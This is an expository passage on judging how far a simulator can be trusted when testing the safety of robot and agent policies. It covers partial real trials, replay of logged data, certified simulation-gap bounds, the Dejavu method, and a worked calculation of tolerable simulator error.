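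If a single failure could kill someone, the evaluator shouldn't run the policy in full. She can still run part of it, for example by stopping a robot before it reaches a dummy hand, and compare the real path with the simulated one. She can also use logs of a policy already in service. *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (2026) sets a simulator to a state from real data, repeats the recorded action and compares the next states. Setting the state is easy for a simulated robot whose state is its joint positions and velocities, but much harder for a website with hidden state. The comparison also tests the simulator only on actions that the old policy took.

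*Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) bounds the gap between a mathematical model of a system and a detailed simulator of it. With a stated probability, the simulator's average response to action u in state x lies within γ(x, u) of the model's. A developer could then accept only policies that stay safe in the model for every response within that margin. A wide margin may rule out every useful policy. The margin also doesn't cover differences between the simulator and reality.

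*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) criticises the common practice of running trials of "the very policy whose safety is in doubt". Its method, Dejavu, aims to ensure that, with high probability, every policy in an unlimited series of updates is safe, however inaccurate the simulator. Simulated runs alone cannot provide this guarantee, because they do not show how large the simulator's unknown faults are. The paper tests Dejavu on three benchmarks with deliberately miscalibrated simulators.

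If the evaluator has no relevant real data, she can still calculate how wrong the simulator would have to be to change her decision. If the simulated rate of serious damage is one in 10,000 and the highest acceptable rate is one in 1,000, the policy is acceptable unless the simulator misses more than nine in ten real failures. She then has to judge whether it could miss that many, perhaps by checking how often it has reproduced known accidents.
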